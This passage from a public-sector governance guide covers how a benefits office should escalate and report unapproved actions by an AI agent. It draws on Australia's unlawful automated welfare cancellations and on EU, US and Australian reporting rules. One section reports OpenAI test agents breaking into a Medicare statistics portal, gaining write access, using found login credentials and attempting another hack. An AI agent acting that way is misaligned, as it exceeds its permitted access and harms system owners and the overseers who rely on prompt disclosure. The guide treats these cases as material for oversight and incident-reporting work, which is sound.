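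A harm threshold would also make it harder for staff to report failures. A caseworker who finds a stopped payment can see that the stop has no approval, but she usually can't see whether the tenant paid rent late or borrowed to cover it. If she has to show harm first, she may not report the stop. Agencies need these reports because automated checks miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

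Nine confirmed cases in a month is a small number. If the office found 400, either its gate would be failing badly or its list of gated actions would include many that do not need approval. If the list were the problem, the head of the office should remove those actions and record the reason, rather than let staff ignore the breaches.

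## Escalating inside the agency instead of settling it within the team

In October, one caseworker in the benefits office approved six suspensions that the payment system had already carried out, and told nobody. The office found out only from its reconciliation in early November. She probably saw no harm in it, since all six incomes were over the limit and she held the delegated power. But from her first late approval, she alone in the office knew that a payment could stop before anyone had approved it.

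The team that runs the system absorbs an event when it corrects or excuses it without anyone else learning of it. Escalation means reporting the event to someone with the authority and independence to decide what happens next. A team that restores a payment within minutes has still absorbed the event if nobody outside the team knows about it.

Suppose the caseworker gave her first late approval on 6 October, and the claimant who later missed a month's allowance had her payment stopped on 20 October. In November nobody yet knew whether the two events had the same cause. If they did, a report on 6 October would have given the office two weeks to find that cause before the second claimant's payment stopped.

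### How teams absorb events

Retrospective approval is tempting because it completes the file. The request is still in the queue, the action looks right, and the "approve" button is available. A manager who opens the file later finds a request, an approval and a suspension, and has to compare the times to notice that the suspension came before the approval. Rejecting the request at that stage also means extra work and an explanation, while approving it takes a second. The caseworker's six approvals out of six don't show whether she considered each case properly or didn't consider them at all.

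A quiet correction can be right for the person concerned. When two other claimants phoned about their suspensions in October, a caseworker lifted both in time. He then closed the calls as ordinary queries, so nobody asked why the payments had stopped. Such corrections help only people who ask, and the claimant who missed her allowance had not phoned.

A technical team may treat the same event as a software defect and close the ticket once the code is fixed. That label is often accurate, but it doesn't cover who lost money or whether anyone had the power to take it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs a computer system that penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. Two faults kept some people in the harshest penalty stage for too long. According to DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References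 Committee* (2025), the department "incorrectly characterised" the problem in 2020 and identified its effect only in July 2023. The problem may well have looked harmless in 2020, since the government had paused the requirements because of COVID. The faults affected 1,165 people, some of whom lost a whole fortnightly payment or had their payments cancelled. The repair created another fault, which affected 73 more.

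Waiting for certainty can allow actions that may be unauthorised to continue, even though it looks like the most responsible choice. Suppose a lawyer tells the head of payments that the office's delegation may not cover suspensions for households with children. She asks for written advice and lets the AI agent continue the suspensions in the meantime, because the advice may well clear the process and a needless stop would be embarrassing. She has not hidden anything from her colleagues, and several people are working on the question, but the claimants do not know that the office doubts its power to make the suspensions.

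### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

DEWR waited in this way for almost ten months. The fullest account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025). The case involved conventional automation, which follows rules written by programmers, rather than an AI agent. It is still relevant to agents because the legal defect was the same: payments stopped although nobody had made the decision the law required.

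The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets penalties for job seekers who do not meet their "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. DEWR is responsible for the policy, while another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on the penalties. People who accumulate demerits can end up in a penalty zone, where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the system cancels the payment, and the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again.

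Until April 2022, the law required officials at this last stage to impose the penalty if they were satisfied that the person had persistently failed to meet the obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced the word "must" with "may" and also required officials to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

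Nobody changed the software. An official decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer, and if the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment at once. Officials did not consider the new question, and the system gave them no opportunity to do so. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 this led to 985 cancellations affecting 964 people, according to DEWR. (Text copied from the Ombudsman's report can show 9,642 people, because the number of a footnote runs on from the figure.)

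A person took part in all 985 cases, so an auditor who asked only whether a human was involved would have passed every one. But the official had answered only the question about the excuse, and the system treated that answer as a decision on another question. Australian social security law allows the department's secretary, its most senior official, to arrange for programs to make decisions, but the cancellations were unlawful because neither an official nor the program exercised the discretion.

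The agencies came close to finding the problem before the amendment became law. In April 2021, DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. DEWR described the change from "must" to "may" as adding flexibility and said it did not want to alter policies or processes. Services Australia asked for more detail and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no further questions after that email, and Services Australia could not produce a record of how it had reached its view. Within DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment would do.

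Services Australia had asked the right question four years before the Ombudsman did, but the people who answered it wanted to keep the process as it was, and their answer ended the matter.

### Why the quality checks missed the error

Both agencies had several quality checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and the histories of people entering the penalty zone, trained decision-makers and tested the software before each release. The tests compared the software with its business rules, which described in writing what it was supposed to do. Nobody had revised the process to reflect the new discretion, so a system that cancelled payments automatically still matched those rules.

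Services Australia had a quality-checking system that looked for decisions unsupported by legislation or policy. In October 2021 it also set up a team to investigate cases where a customer had suffered a significant adverse outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought neither was likely to have found the error, because the agency assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. A cancellation that followed the usual process gave checkers no reason to flag it. Under its agreement with DEWR, Services Australia also had to supply case studies on penalties, but only as required.

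More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because they all relied on the same wrong assumption. The Ombudsman's guidance says testing should start with the legislation and be repeated after every modification. The consulting firm Deloitte later attempted something closer to this. In June 2025 it reported that the system's logic did not match the policy and legislative intent, and that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. But according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review did not examine Services Australia's systems or human decision-making, so it would not have tested whether officials were considering each person's circumstances.

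The benefits office's reconciliation has the same weakness, since it relies on a list of actions requiring human approval that may no longer match the law. DEWR's error went unnoticed for about 17 months, until external lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising the department on a separate issue.

### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the lawyers' concern. It received draft advice in March 2024, paused the cancellations on 4 July and received the final advice in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, accepted that some events had added to the delay but called a delay of almost ten months unacceptable. He was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought it knew enough to act by March 2024, yet it continued "against the interests of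 those affected". He concluded that the department appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers.

DEWR's account starts later than the Ombudsman's timeline. Natalie James, then the department's secretary, told a Senate committee in February 2025 that it became clear in July 2024 that the cancellations might be invalid, and that the department stopped them immediately. The two accounts are compatible, because the department responded immediately after reaching its own conclusion but almost ten months after the first warning. If a deadline runs from when an agency is sure, the agency can postpone it by taking longer to become sure.

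If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 of those came after the draft advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the case, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), records that 604 people had received A$872,963.80 in compensation by 1 December 2025, or about A$1,445 each. If the department had paused cancellations and they had proved lawful, it would have paid about A$53,000 a month to people whose payments it could have cancelled, assuming 36 or 37 cancellations a month. That figure leaves out any effect on other job seekers, who might have taken their obligations less seriously without the threat of cancellation. Even so, it is a small sum for a national department, whereas each cancellation took four weeks' income from someone already living below the poverty line.

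The pause was also incomplete. After 4 July, the system wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a separate power, which covers people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR did not pause cancellations under that power until 24 September. In February 2025, a letter from Services Australia still warned a job seeker that the next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR does not appear to have updated its guidelines for employment service providers, the outside organisations that supervise job seekers, until June 2025. Anyone who orders a pause therefore needs a list of every way the system can stop a payment, and has to tell the staff who write to claimants.

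### The agencies' replies and later remedies

James apologised to the affected job seekers at the February 2025 hearing. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, the committee's account of its hearings, records that she said of the failures, "it is my responsibility and not the minister's". DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report. It acknowledged that its governance and assurance were "fragmented across legal, policy and operations" and set up a programme to bring them together. Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that concerned it and promised training for decision-makers and a protocol with DEWR on who does what when a law changes.

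In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR's way of compensating people was not fair or reasonable. DEWR could recommend compensation for 603 people from its own records. It invited the other 361 to send more information about their cancellations, some of which were more than three years old. Only 54 did, and 37 of them qualified. A second look at DEWR's records added 11 more. The Ombudsman said people should not have to reconstruct their losses after DEWR's own error and delay. He noted that they might have gathered the evidence while events were fresh in their minds if DEWR had acted sooner.

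Many of them would also have found it hard to challenge the department. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

The repair is still unfinished. The Point (2026) reported that the government had announced A$44 million to fix known problems, largely for human decision-makers. In August 2026 a later secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until safeguards were in place, probably until early 2027. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect, and that month it also began inviting more people to claim compensation. The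 Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. By the centre's count, DEWR had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules now back in force.

### An escalation rule

The benefits office can write a rule that addresses each of these failures. The rule should begin with triggers that staff can recognise without judging how serious an event is:

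| Trigger | How the office notices | Event it would have sent on |
|---|---|---|
| A gated action ran without approval, or before it | Reconciliation, or a caseworker who finds that a waiting request has already taken effect | The six late approvals |
| Someone reversed a gated action that the agent had carried out | Payment system log | The two suspensions lifted after phone calls |
| A defect report concerns a gated action or a payment's status | Ticketing system | The fault that DEWR misjudged in 2020 |
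| A lawyer, auditor or member of staff doubts that a gated action is lawful | Whoever hears the doubt writes it down | The lawyers' warning of September 2023 |
| The law or delegation behind a gated action is due to change | The legal team's list of new legislation | The change from "must" to "may" |
| Someone switches a gate off or bypasses it | Log of changes to settings | A supervisor's automatic approvals during a backlog |

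Harm and blame do not appear in the table. The governance team considers harm later, when it grades the event. Software can send several of these reports automatically. The office should also change the caseworkers' screen so that a "report" button replaces the "approve" button once a suspension has taken effect. In October, approving the request may have been the only way to clear it from the queue.

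Each report should go to the governance team's duty officer and the office's legal adviser, with a copy to the head of payments. The head of payments needs to know about the event because she owns the system, but she should not be able to close the report because she is also responsible for the agent's performance. Sending the report to two people outside her team makes it harder for either to set it aside. If the governance and payments teams disagree, the head of the office decides. Whoever closes a report records the reason, so that the office can later explain a decision such as Services Australia's in 2021.

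If a report raises a doubt about the law, at least one person who had no part in designing the process should read it. DEWR's lawyers had drafted the amendment on the policy team's instructions, and only outsiders noticed the conflict with the software.

**Deadlines.** The time should run from the first doubt. The benefits office might set these limits:

- Within one hour, the duty officer confirms receipt and decides whether to pause the action.
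- Within two working days, the legal adviser gives a provisional view with reasons, if there is a question of law.
- Within ten working days, the head of the office reviews any report that is still open.

The exact time limits are a matter of judgement, and the payment calendar may require shorter ones, but the consequence of missing a limit matters more. If the provisional legal view has not arrived after two working days, the action should stop until it does. Otherwise a delay in giving advice has the same effect as approval. Under this rule, DEWR would have paused cancellations within days of the September 2023 warning unless a lawyer had been willing to defend them in writing.

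Every recipient needs a stand-in with the same powers, and the reporting system should forward a report automatically if nobody confirms receipt within an hour. The rule should list posts as well as names. DEWR was formed in July 2022 when a larger department was split, less than three months after the law changed. In such a reorganisation, a report addressed to one official or unit can easily end up in a mailbox that nobody reads.

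The duty officer should be able to pause an action on reasonable suspicion, without the system owner's consent. James described a similar standard for herself in February 2025. She said that if she had reasonable concerns that the framework was not operating lawfully, she had a duty to change it, and that if she could not change it, she could pause the affected decisions.

At the same hearing, she declined to suspend the wider framework. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* quotes her as saying that she needed "sufficient information to make a decision" and could not refuse to make decisions that the law required. This objection is serious where a statute requires an official to act, but much weaker where the official "may" act, as with the cancellations after April 2022 and the benefits office's suspensions. DEWR did pause two more types of penalty on 5 and 6 March,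 about a week after the hearing.

The duty officer should be able to pause actions that take money or rights away from people. Pausing outgoing allowances could leave tenants without their rent money, so the head of the office should make that decision. The payments team should not be able to restart an action alone after the duty officer has paused it.

DEWR's experience explains the reason for each part of the rule, but it does not show that the rule would work. An adviser with two days to respond may write "probably lawful" to meet the deadline. Lawyers who shared DEWR's 2021 assumptions might have written the same, and the cancellations would have continued, supported by a signed opinion. A review by the head of the office after ten days gives some protection, as does asking an outside lawyer.

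### Protecting staff who report

The caseworker who approved the six suspensions late is now one of the office's best witnesses. She can say what her screen showed, whether the same thing happened in September and whether her colleagues also approved requests late. She is also the easiest person to blame. If the office starts with a disciplinary case against her, her colleagues will have good reason to keep quiet about their own late approvals.

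Australia saw the results of suppressing concerns in Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. The Royal Commission into the scheme, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, listed the suppression of concerns among the things that can go wrong in such a project, alongside poor design and disregard for the technology's consequences.

Anonymity offers this caseworker little protection, since her name is in the approval records. The office should therefore promise in advance not to discipline anyone for making a report, for an honest mistake that the report reveals, or for a false alarm. Staff should be able to go straight to the duty officer without asking their line manager, and time spent reporting should not count against their targets. Anyone treated badly for reporting, for example with a poor appraisal or worse shifts, should be able to complain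 to someone outside the management line. The duty officer should also tell the person who reported what happened as a result, because staff who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

The same promise should cover contractors and outside advisers, who may worry about losing future work. The lawyers who warned DEWR raised a problem the department had not asked them about.

The promise should not protect someone who alters the time of an approval, or who knows the rule and keeps approving requests late without reporting them. In October, however, the benefits office had no rule requiring caseworkers to report late approvals, so it would be unfair to punish this caseworker for her silence. The office could invite all caseworkers to report earlier cases by the end of November and treat those reports as on time. Reconciliation will find most late approvals anyway, so staff have little to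 gain from concealing them, and staff can provide explanations that the logs do not contain.

An internal promise also cannot replace protection in law. Legal protection for public servants who report wrongdoing varies between countries and may depend on whom they tell and how. The legal adviser should check the wording of the promise before the office publishes it, so that staff do not rely on protection they do not have.

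### Should teams handle minor events themselves?

There is a good case for leaving small events to the team. Caseworkers know the claims and can often correct a mistake in minutes. If every slip leads to a report, they may see reporting as a punishment for noticing things. Senior people do not necessarily act faster. DEWR's lawyers and advisers discussed the cancellations for months while the system continued to make them. A caseworker with the power to restore payments could have helped some of the people affected much sooner.

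The team decides what is minor, but it usually sees one case at a time. Each of the six late approvals was minor on its own. Each of DEWR's 985 cancellations followed the normal process, and an official reviewing one of them would have found a job seeker without a reasonable excuse and a matching penalty. Someone had to compare the process with the statute to see the problem. A team also has an interest in calling its own failures minor, even if its members are honest.

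The office can resolve much of this by letting the team correct events but not close them. A caseworker can restore a wrongly stopped payment immediately, provided she preserves the record and reports what she did. The governance team then decides how much further work each event needs. If a report takes ten minutes, October's nine suspensions would have taken an hour and a half of staff time to report.

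The team can handle some events without escalating them. If a caseworker approves a letter with the wrong office address and the agent sends it as approved, the agent has not acted without approval, so the team can treat the mistake as an ordinary error. The team can also clear false alarms that fit a written rule, such as those caused by a batch of approvals arriving late from the approval service.

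Unapproved executions with little potential for harm fall between these and the serious cases. For example, the agent might change the contact hours on a claimant's file without the approval the office requires. The team can correct the entry, look for the cause and add one line to the register. The governance team should check a random sample of these entries each month, and take over when the same fault appears a third time within 30 days. The governance team should count the faults itself, because the other team could record each recurrence under a new name and never reach the threshold.

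## Reporting to regulators, vendors and the people affected

At about eleven on Tuesday, the benefits office's legal adviser receives the duty officer's record of the three suspensions. She has to work out who outside the office must be told about them, and how soon. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other problems, such as dangerous products, leaked data and hacked networks. As of December 2026, the law often doesn't require an agency to report a failed approval gate to any outside body if nobody lost money.

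### The EU AI Act's serious-incident rule

Article 73 of the EU AI Act (Article 62 in drafts) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An office that buys a finished agent and uses it is a deployer, but one that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name is probably the provider and would have to report serious incidents itself.

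The Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same kinds of harm as the OECD's, but it is stricter. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and a breach of rights counts only if it infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

An infringement of fundamental-rights obligations can count even if nobody loses money. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that suspends an allowance without a caseworker may have made such a decision, but the office could argue that a suspension lasting less than six hours, with no payment due, had no significant effect. A breach of the national statute under which the office "may" suspend would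 not be enough by itself, because that statute is not EU law.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Since the deployer's knowledge may start the reporting period, an office that waits ten days before telling its vendor may leave the vendor only five days to report. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so the office should refuse a vendor's offer of an immediate patch.

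Under Article 26, an office that deploys an AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report.

### What the postponement changed

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed three sections of the Act to December 2027 for benefits systems. Article 26 is in one of them, so the deployer's duties to inform the provider and keep logs do not apply yet.

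Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the regulation did not postpone it, so Pustozerova and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply. The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in service before the new start date from nearly the whole Act, not just the postponed sections, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

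The argument that no duty applies yet therefore seems stronger for a benefits agent already in use, but the question is open. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template for consultation that September (*AI Act*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. An office can use the template now. It should also tell its vendor about incidents without waiting for 2027, since the vendor may hold the only full logs.

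According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a vendor that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

### The GDPR's 72 hours

Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned without undue delay.

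The GDPR's definition of a data breach covers leaks, but it also covers a breach of security that leads to the unlawful alteration of personal data. On Tuesday the agent altered the payment status of three claimants without authority. It is arguable whether a failed approval gate is a breach of security. If the gate controls who may change a record, it works as an access control and its failure looks like a breach. If its only purpose is to make a caseworker consider each case, the failure looks more like an unlawful decision, which other parts of the GDPR cover. The office's data protection officer should settle this in writing on the first day, because the reporting deadline keeps running during the discussion.

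The duty officer confirmed at 10:16 on Tuesday that nobody had opened the three requests, so the deadline for reporting the breach would be 10:16 on Friday. By then a caseworker had restored the payments, and the remaining risk to the claimants was probably too small to require a report. The office must still document the breach internally, including its effects and how the office responded.

The October case is more awkward because the governance team learned of the late approvals in November, but the caseworker who gave them knew on 6 October that a payment had stopped too early. A data protection authority could argue that the office became aware that day, in which case the 72 hours ran out weeks before the governance team knew.

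The EU may relax these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025) and requiring a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk. That threshold currently applies only to telling individuals, according to TrustArc, a privacy software company. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) confirms that it keeps both changes. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the 72-hour limit and the lower threshold remain the law. If the proposal passes, data protection authorities will hear of very few unapproved executions that did no harm.

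### The United States and Virginia

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), or OMB memorandum M-25-21, sets the AI rules for US federal agencies. It treats AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, access to critical government services. An agent that suspends housing allowances would probably qualify. The agency must monitor such a system for adverse impacts and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. It must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate. If the system does not meet the memo's minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

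None of those practices requires an agency to report individual failures to an outside body. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice, but has to report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days. An agency might therefore have to tell OMB if it deliberately removes the approval gate from a high-impact system, but would not have to if the gate fails by accident.

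The Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines an incident as an event that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. A violation of a security policy counts even if it causes no harm. Agencies report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose notification guidelines allow one hour after the agency's security staff identify a potential compromise. Agencies also report major incidents to Congress within seven days. If an agency's security policy lists the actions that need human approval, taking one without approval is fairly clearly an incident. If the list appears only in an operations manual, the security team may decide that it isn't responsible for the event.

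State agencies have their own rules. The template from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics is not law, but it includes a table of whom to notify:

| Event | Whom to notify | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of the state's data practices act | Chief data officer and attorney general | 24 hours |
| Security issue or breach | The state IT agency's security centre | 24 hours |
| Inaccurate AI-generated personal information affected decisions | The individuals | 48 hours |
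| An unauthorised AI system received citizens' personal information | The individuals and the chief data officer, and the attorney general if required | 48 hours |
| Staff broke a policy without exposing data | Agency leadership | 48 hours |

For a vendor's breach, the contract and the state act set the limit. The table has no row for an accurate action that nobody approved. The closest row covers staff who break a policy, and under it the matter stays inside the agency. It does not quite fit, because no staff member broke a policy. Legal counsel should therefore check early whether the missing approval violated the data practices act, because a violation would bring in the attorney general within a day.

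### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act requires agencies to notify the information commissioner and the individuals concerned when personal information is lost, or is accessed or disclosed without authorisation, and this is likely to cause someone serious harm. An agency that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. The Act's definition of a breach does not mention alteration, which the GDPR's definition includes. If an AI agent wrongly changes a payment status but exposes no personal information, the incident will usually fall outside the scheme, even if the claimant misses her rent as a result.

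Australian agencies report cyber security incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, but an approval gate that failed because of a wrong setting does not clearly count as one. The government's AI policy defines incidents by harm unless an agency adds to the definition. If an AI system acts without approval but causes no harm, any report outside the agency will therefore probably be voluntary.

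### The nine October suspensions

Suppose the office confirms all nine October suspensions at 09:00 on 5 November. The table applies each set of rules to them as if the office were in that jurisdiction.

| Rule | Six approved late | Two lifted after a phone call | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Only if the suspension infringed EU fundamental-rights obligations | Same test | Same test, but a significant effect is easier to show |
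| GDPR, report to the authority | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, if the suspension counts as a breach |
| GDPR, notice to the claimant | No | Probably not | Probably |
| M-25-21 | No report | No report | No report |
| US cyber-incident law | Yes, if a security policy required the approval | Same test | Same test |
| Virginia's template | Agency leadership | The claimants, if inaccurate AI output led to the suspension | Same test |
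| Australian data breach scheme | No | No | No, unless someone saw or lost her data |

The GDPR deadline would be 09:00 on 8 November, even if that is a Sunday. Virginia's 48-hour deadline would be 09:00 on 7 November, and the AI Act's 15-day deadline would be 20 November.

An office that reported only what the law clearly requires might tell a European regulator about one claimant and an Australian regulator about none. It would almost never report the six late approvals, although they show that payments could stop before anyone had decided. The office should therefore send its ombudsman or external auditor the monthly count and rate of unapproved executions, with a line on each cause. This could lead to critical headlines, but a failure rate of 0.375% that the office published itself is easier to defend than one an ombudsman uncovers after a complaint.

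Reports on agents also need more detail than most forms cover. Pustozerova and colleagues want them to include the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident and the agent's permissions, tools, memory and level of autonomy. The experts they consulted warned that reports may leak data or attract attackers. As in the duty officer's first record, the office can use request numbers instead of names and should leave out credentials.

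### OpenAI's disclosures to governments

An agency may also depend on a company to tell it what an AI agent has done. In 2026 an OpenAI test agent entered an Australian government website, and the government heard about it almost three months later. OpenAI held most of the evidence and decided when to share it. No Australian agency had deployed the agent, so no agency approval gate failed.

OpenAI had given an AI agent an internal test question about Australia's public spending on medicines. On 18 June, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. Stone (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the agent gained high-level access that let it write files to the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that it viewed unpublished aggregate statistics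 and internal file names. The portal is separate from patient records, and the government found no evidence that the agent accessed them.

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity for misaligned behaviour. It emailed Services Australia 30 days after that, on 10 September, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and it was giving the organisations technical information to help their investigations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded in a post reported by The Irish Times that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and said it was prioritising disclosures by severity.

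Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. The company had sent the email to a public mailbox. Stone points out that OpenAI had roughly 75 staff in Australia and a lobbying firm, and had been in touch with ministers' offices about its announcements. ITPro describes the address as a mailbox for disclosures, which makes the choice somewhat easier to defend, since security researchers normally report weaknesses through such addresses. Even so, a company that has government contacts should also phone them.

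OpenAI could not report anything during the first 54 days because it had not noticed the intrusion, so the remedy for that delay is better monitoring. It then chose to wait another 30 days. A short warning on 11 August would have let Services Australia secure its own logs while OpenAI checked the details. If an agency keeps web server logs for 60 days, the entries from 18 June would still have existed on 11 August, but by 10 September they would have been gone for 24 days.

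Services Australia was also slow to report the intrusion. It notified the Signals Directorate's cyber security centre on 15 September, five days after the email, and the prime minister's office learned of it the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

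Stone wants disclosure to be a legal duty, and the case supports him. The portal held no individual records, so data breach laws such as the GDPR or Australia's Privacy Act would probably not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. In Europe, OpenAI reported to the AI Office after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required that incident to be reported but may not cover future ones.

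The US cases involve a dispute over what counts as a breach. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, but said that none of the events was a breach. According to the company's account in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the models had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, with no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or changed its data. The Irish Times adds that an agent pulled data from the Census Bureau's website using login credentials it had found online. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, said that another had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. An agency would want to hear about both events, whether or not the company calls them breaches, because it would need to cancel the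 exposed credentials and check whether the attempted hack had really failed.

### What a vendor's notice clause should require

A contract can't bind a company with which the agency has no dealings. For its own vendors, the benefits office should not rely on the law alone. The GDPR requires a processor, a company that handles personal data on the office's behalf, to report a breach without undue delay, but it sets no number of hours and covers only personal data. The contract should fill the gap:

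- The clock starts when the vendor first has reason to suspect an event, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The vendor does not get extra time to validate the facts.
- The clause lists events instead of relying on the word "breach". It covers actions without a required approval, failed attempts, use of credentials the office did not issue for the task, and the same fault at another customer.
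- It also covers the vendor's own test agents if they touch the office's systems.
- The vendor phones the duty officer and then writes to a monitored address. The office tests both every few months.
- The first notice gives the times, the systems and accounts involved, the model version and what remains unknown. Updates follow at fixed intervals.
- The vendor preserves its logs from the moment of suspicion, and the office may share the notice with regulators and affected people.

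A 24-hour limit will produce false alarms, and vendors will object to that. But a duty officer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas the office cannot recover logs it deleted because nobody warned it. The office should be just as quick to notify its vendor. On Tuesday, within 35 minutes of finding the suspensions, it asked the vendor to keep its logs.

### Telling the people affected

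Under Virginia's checklist, a notice should include a plain account of what happened, the personal information involved, what the agency is doing, people's rights, a contact, and any steps they can take to protect themselves. The model letter lists the rights to see and correct one's data and to complain to the attorney general. Those contents suit a data leak, but a claimant whose allowance has stopped first wants to know when the money will arrive and how to challenge the decision, and she may also need something to show her landlord.

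The office could send the claimant who missed October's payment this letter on 5 November:

> On 20 October, our computer system stopped your housing allowance. A caseworker should have made that decision, but none did. Your income was within the limit. We will pay the missing money by 9 November, and you do not need to apply for it. We do not yet know why this happened. We will write again by 26 November, even if we are still investigating. If you paid a late fee, borrowed money or heard from your landlord because of this, please keep any papers and call the number below. We can confirm our mistake to your landlord in writing. You can also ask us to review the suspension, or complain to the ombudsman.

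The letter does not name a cause, because a wrong guess would have to be corrected later and could affect a complaint or court case. The agency also uses the letter to ask about losses early. When the Australian employment department asked job seekers for evidence of their losses years later, few sent any.

Writing to claimants too soon can do harm, but the office can avoid most of it by stating what it knows. On Tuesday, it did not know whether the three claimants' incomes were over the limit. If it had told them only that the suspensions were a mistake, some might have spent money that the office would later reclaim. A frightening letter about a problem that turns out not to exist also does harm, particularly to someone who struggles with official mail. The office should call the claimant who received Tuesday's suspension email the same day to tell her that Friday's payment will arrive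 and that a caseworker will still check her income.

The deadline for a first notice should depend on when the person affected has to act. A claimant with rent due on Friday needs to hear before Friday, but an explanation of the software fault can wait for the investigation. The AI Act and the GDPR similarly allow an organisation to report to regulators in stages.

After taking legal advice, the office should also write to the six people whose suspensions a caseworker approved late. Their case is harder because they lost no money they were entitled to, and a letter might confuse them or raise false hopes. But each had received a notice of a decision that nobody had yet made, and the time to appeal may have started with that notice. Only the office knows about the error, so they cannot raise it unless the office tells them.

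The office should also look for affected people who are not named in the request. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The other customer had never dealt with the assistant and had no reason to suspect its involvement. A suspended housing allowance can also affect a flatmate who shares the rent, or a landlord whom the office pays directly. The office should ask the claimant before contacting them, since a letter about her benefits would disclose her personal data.

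## Establishing what happened

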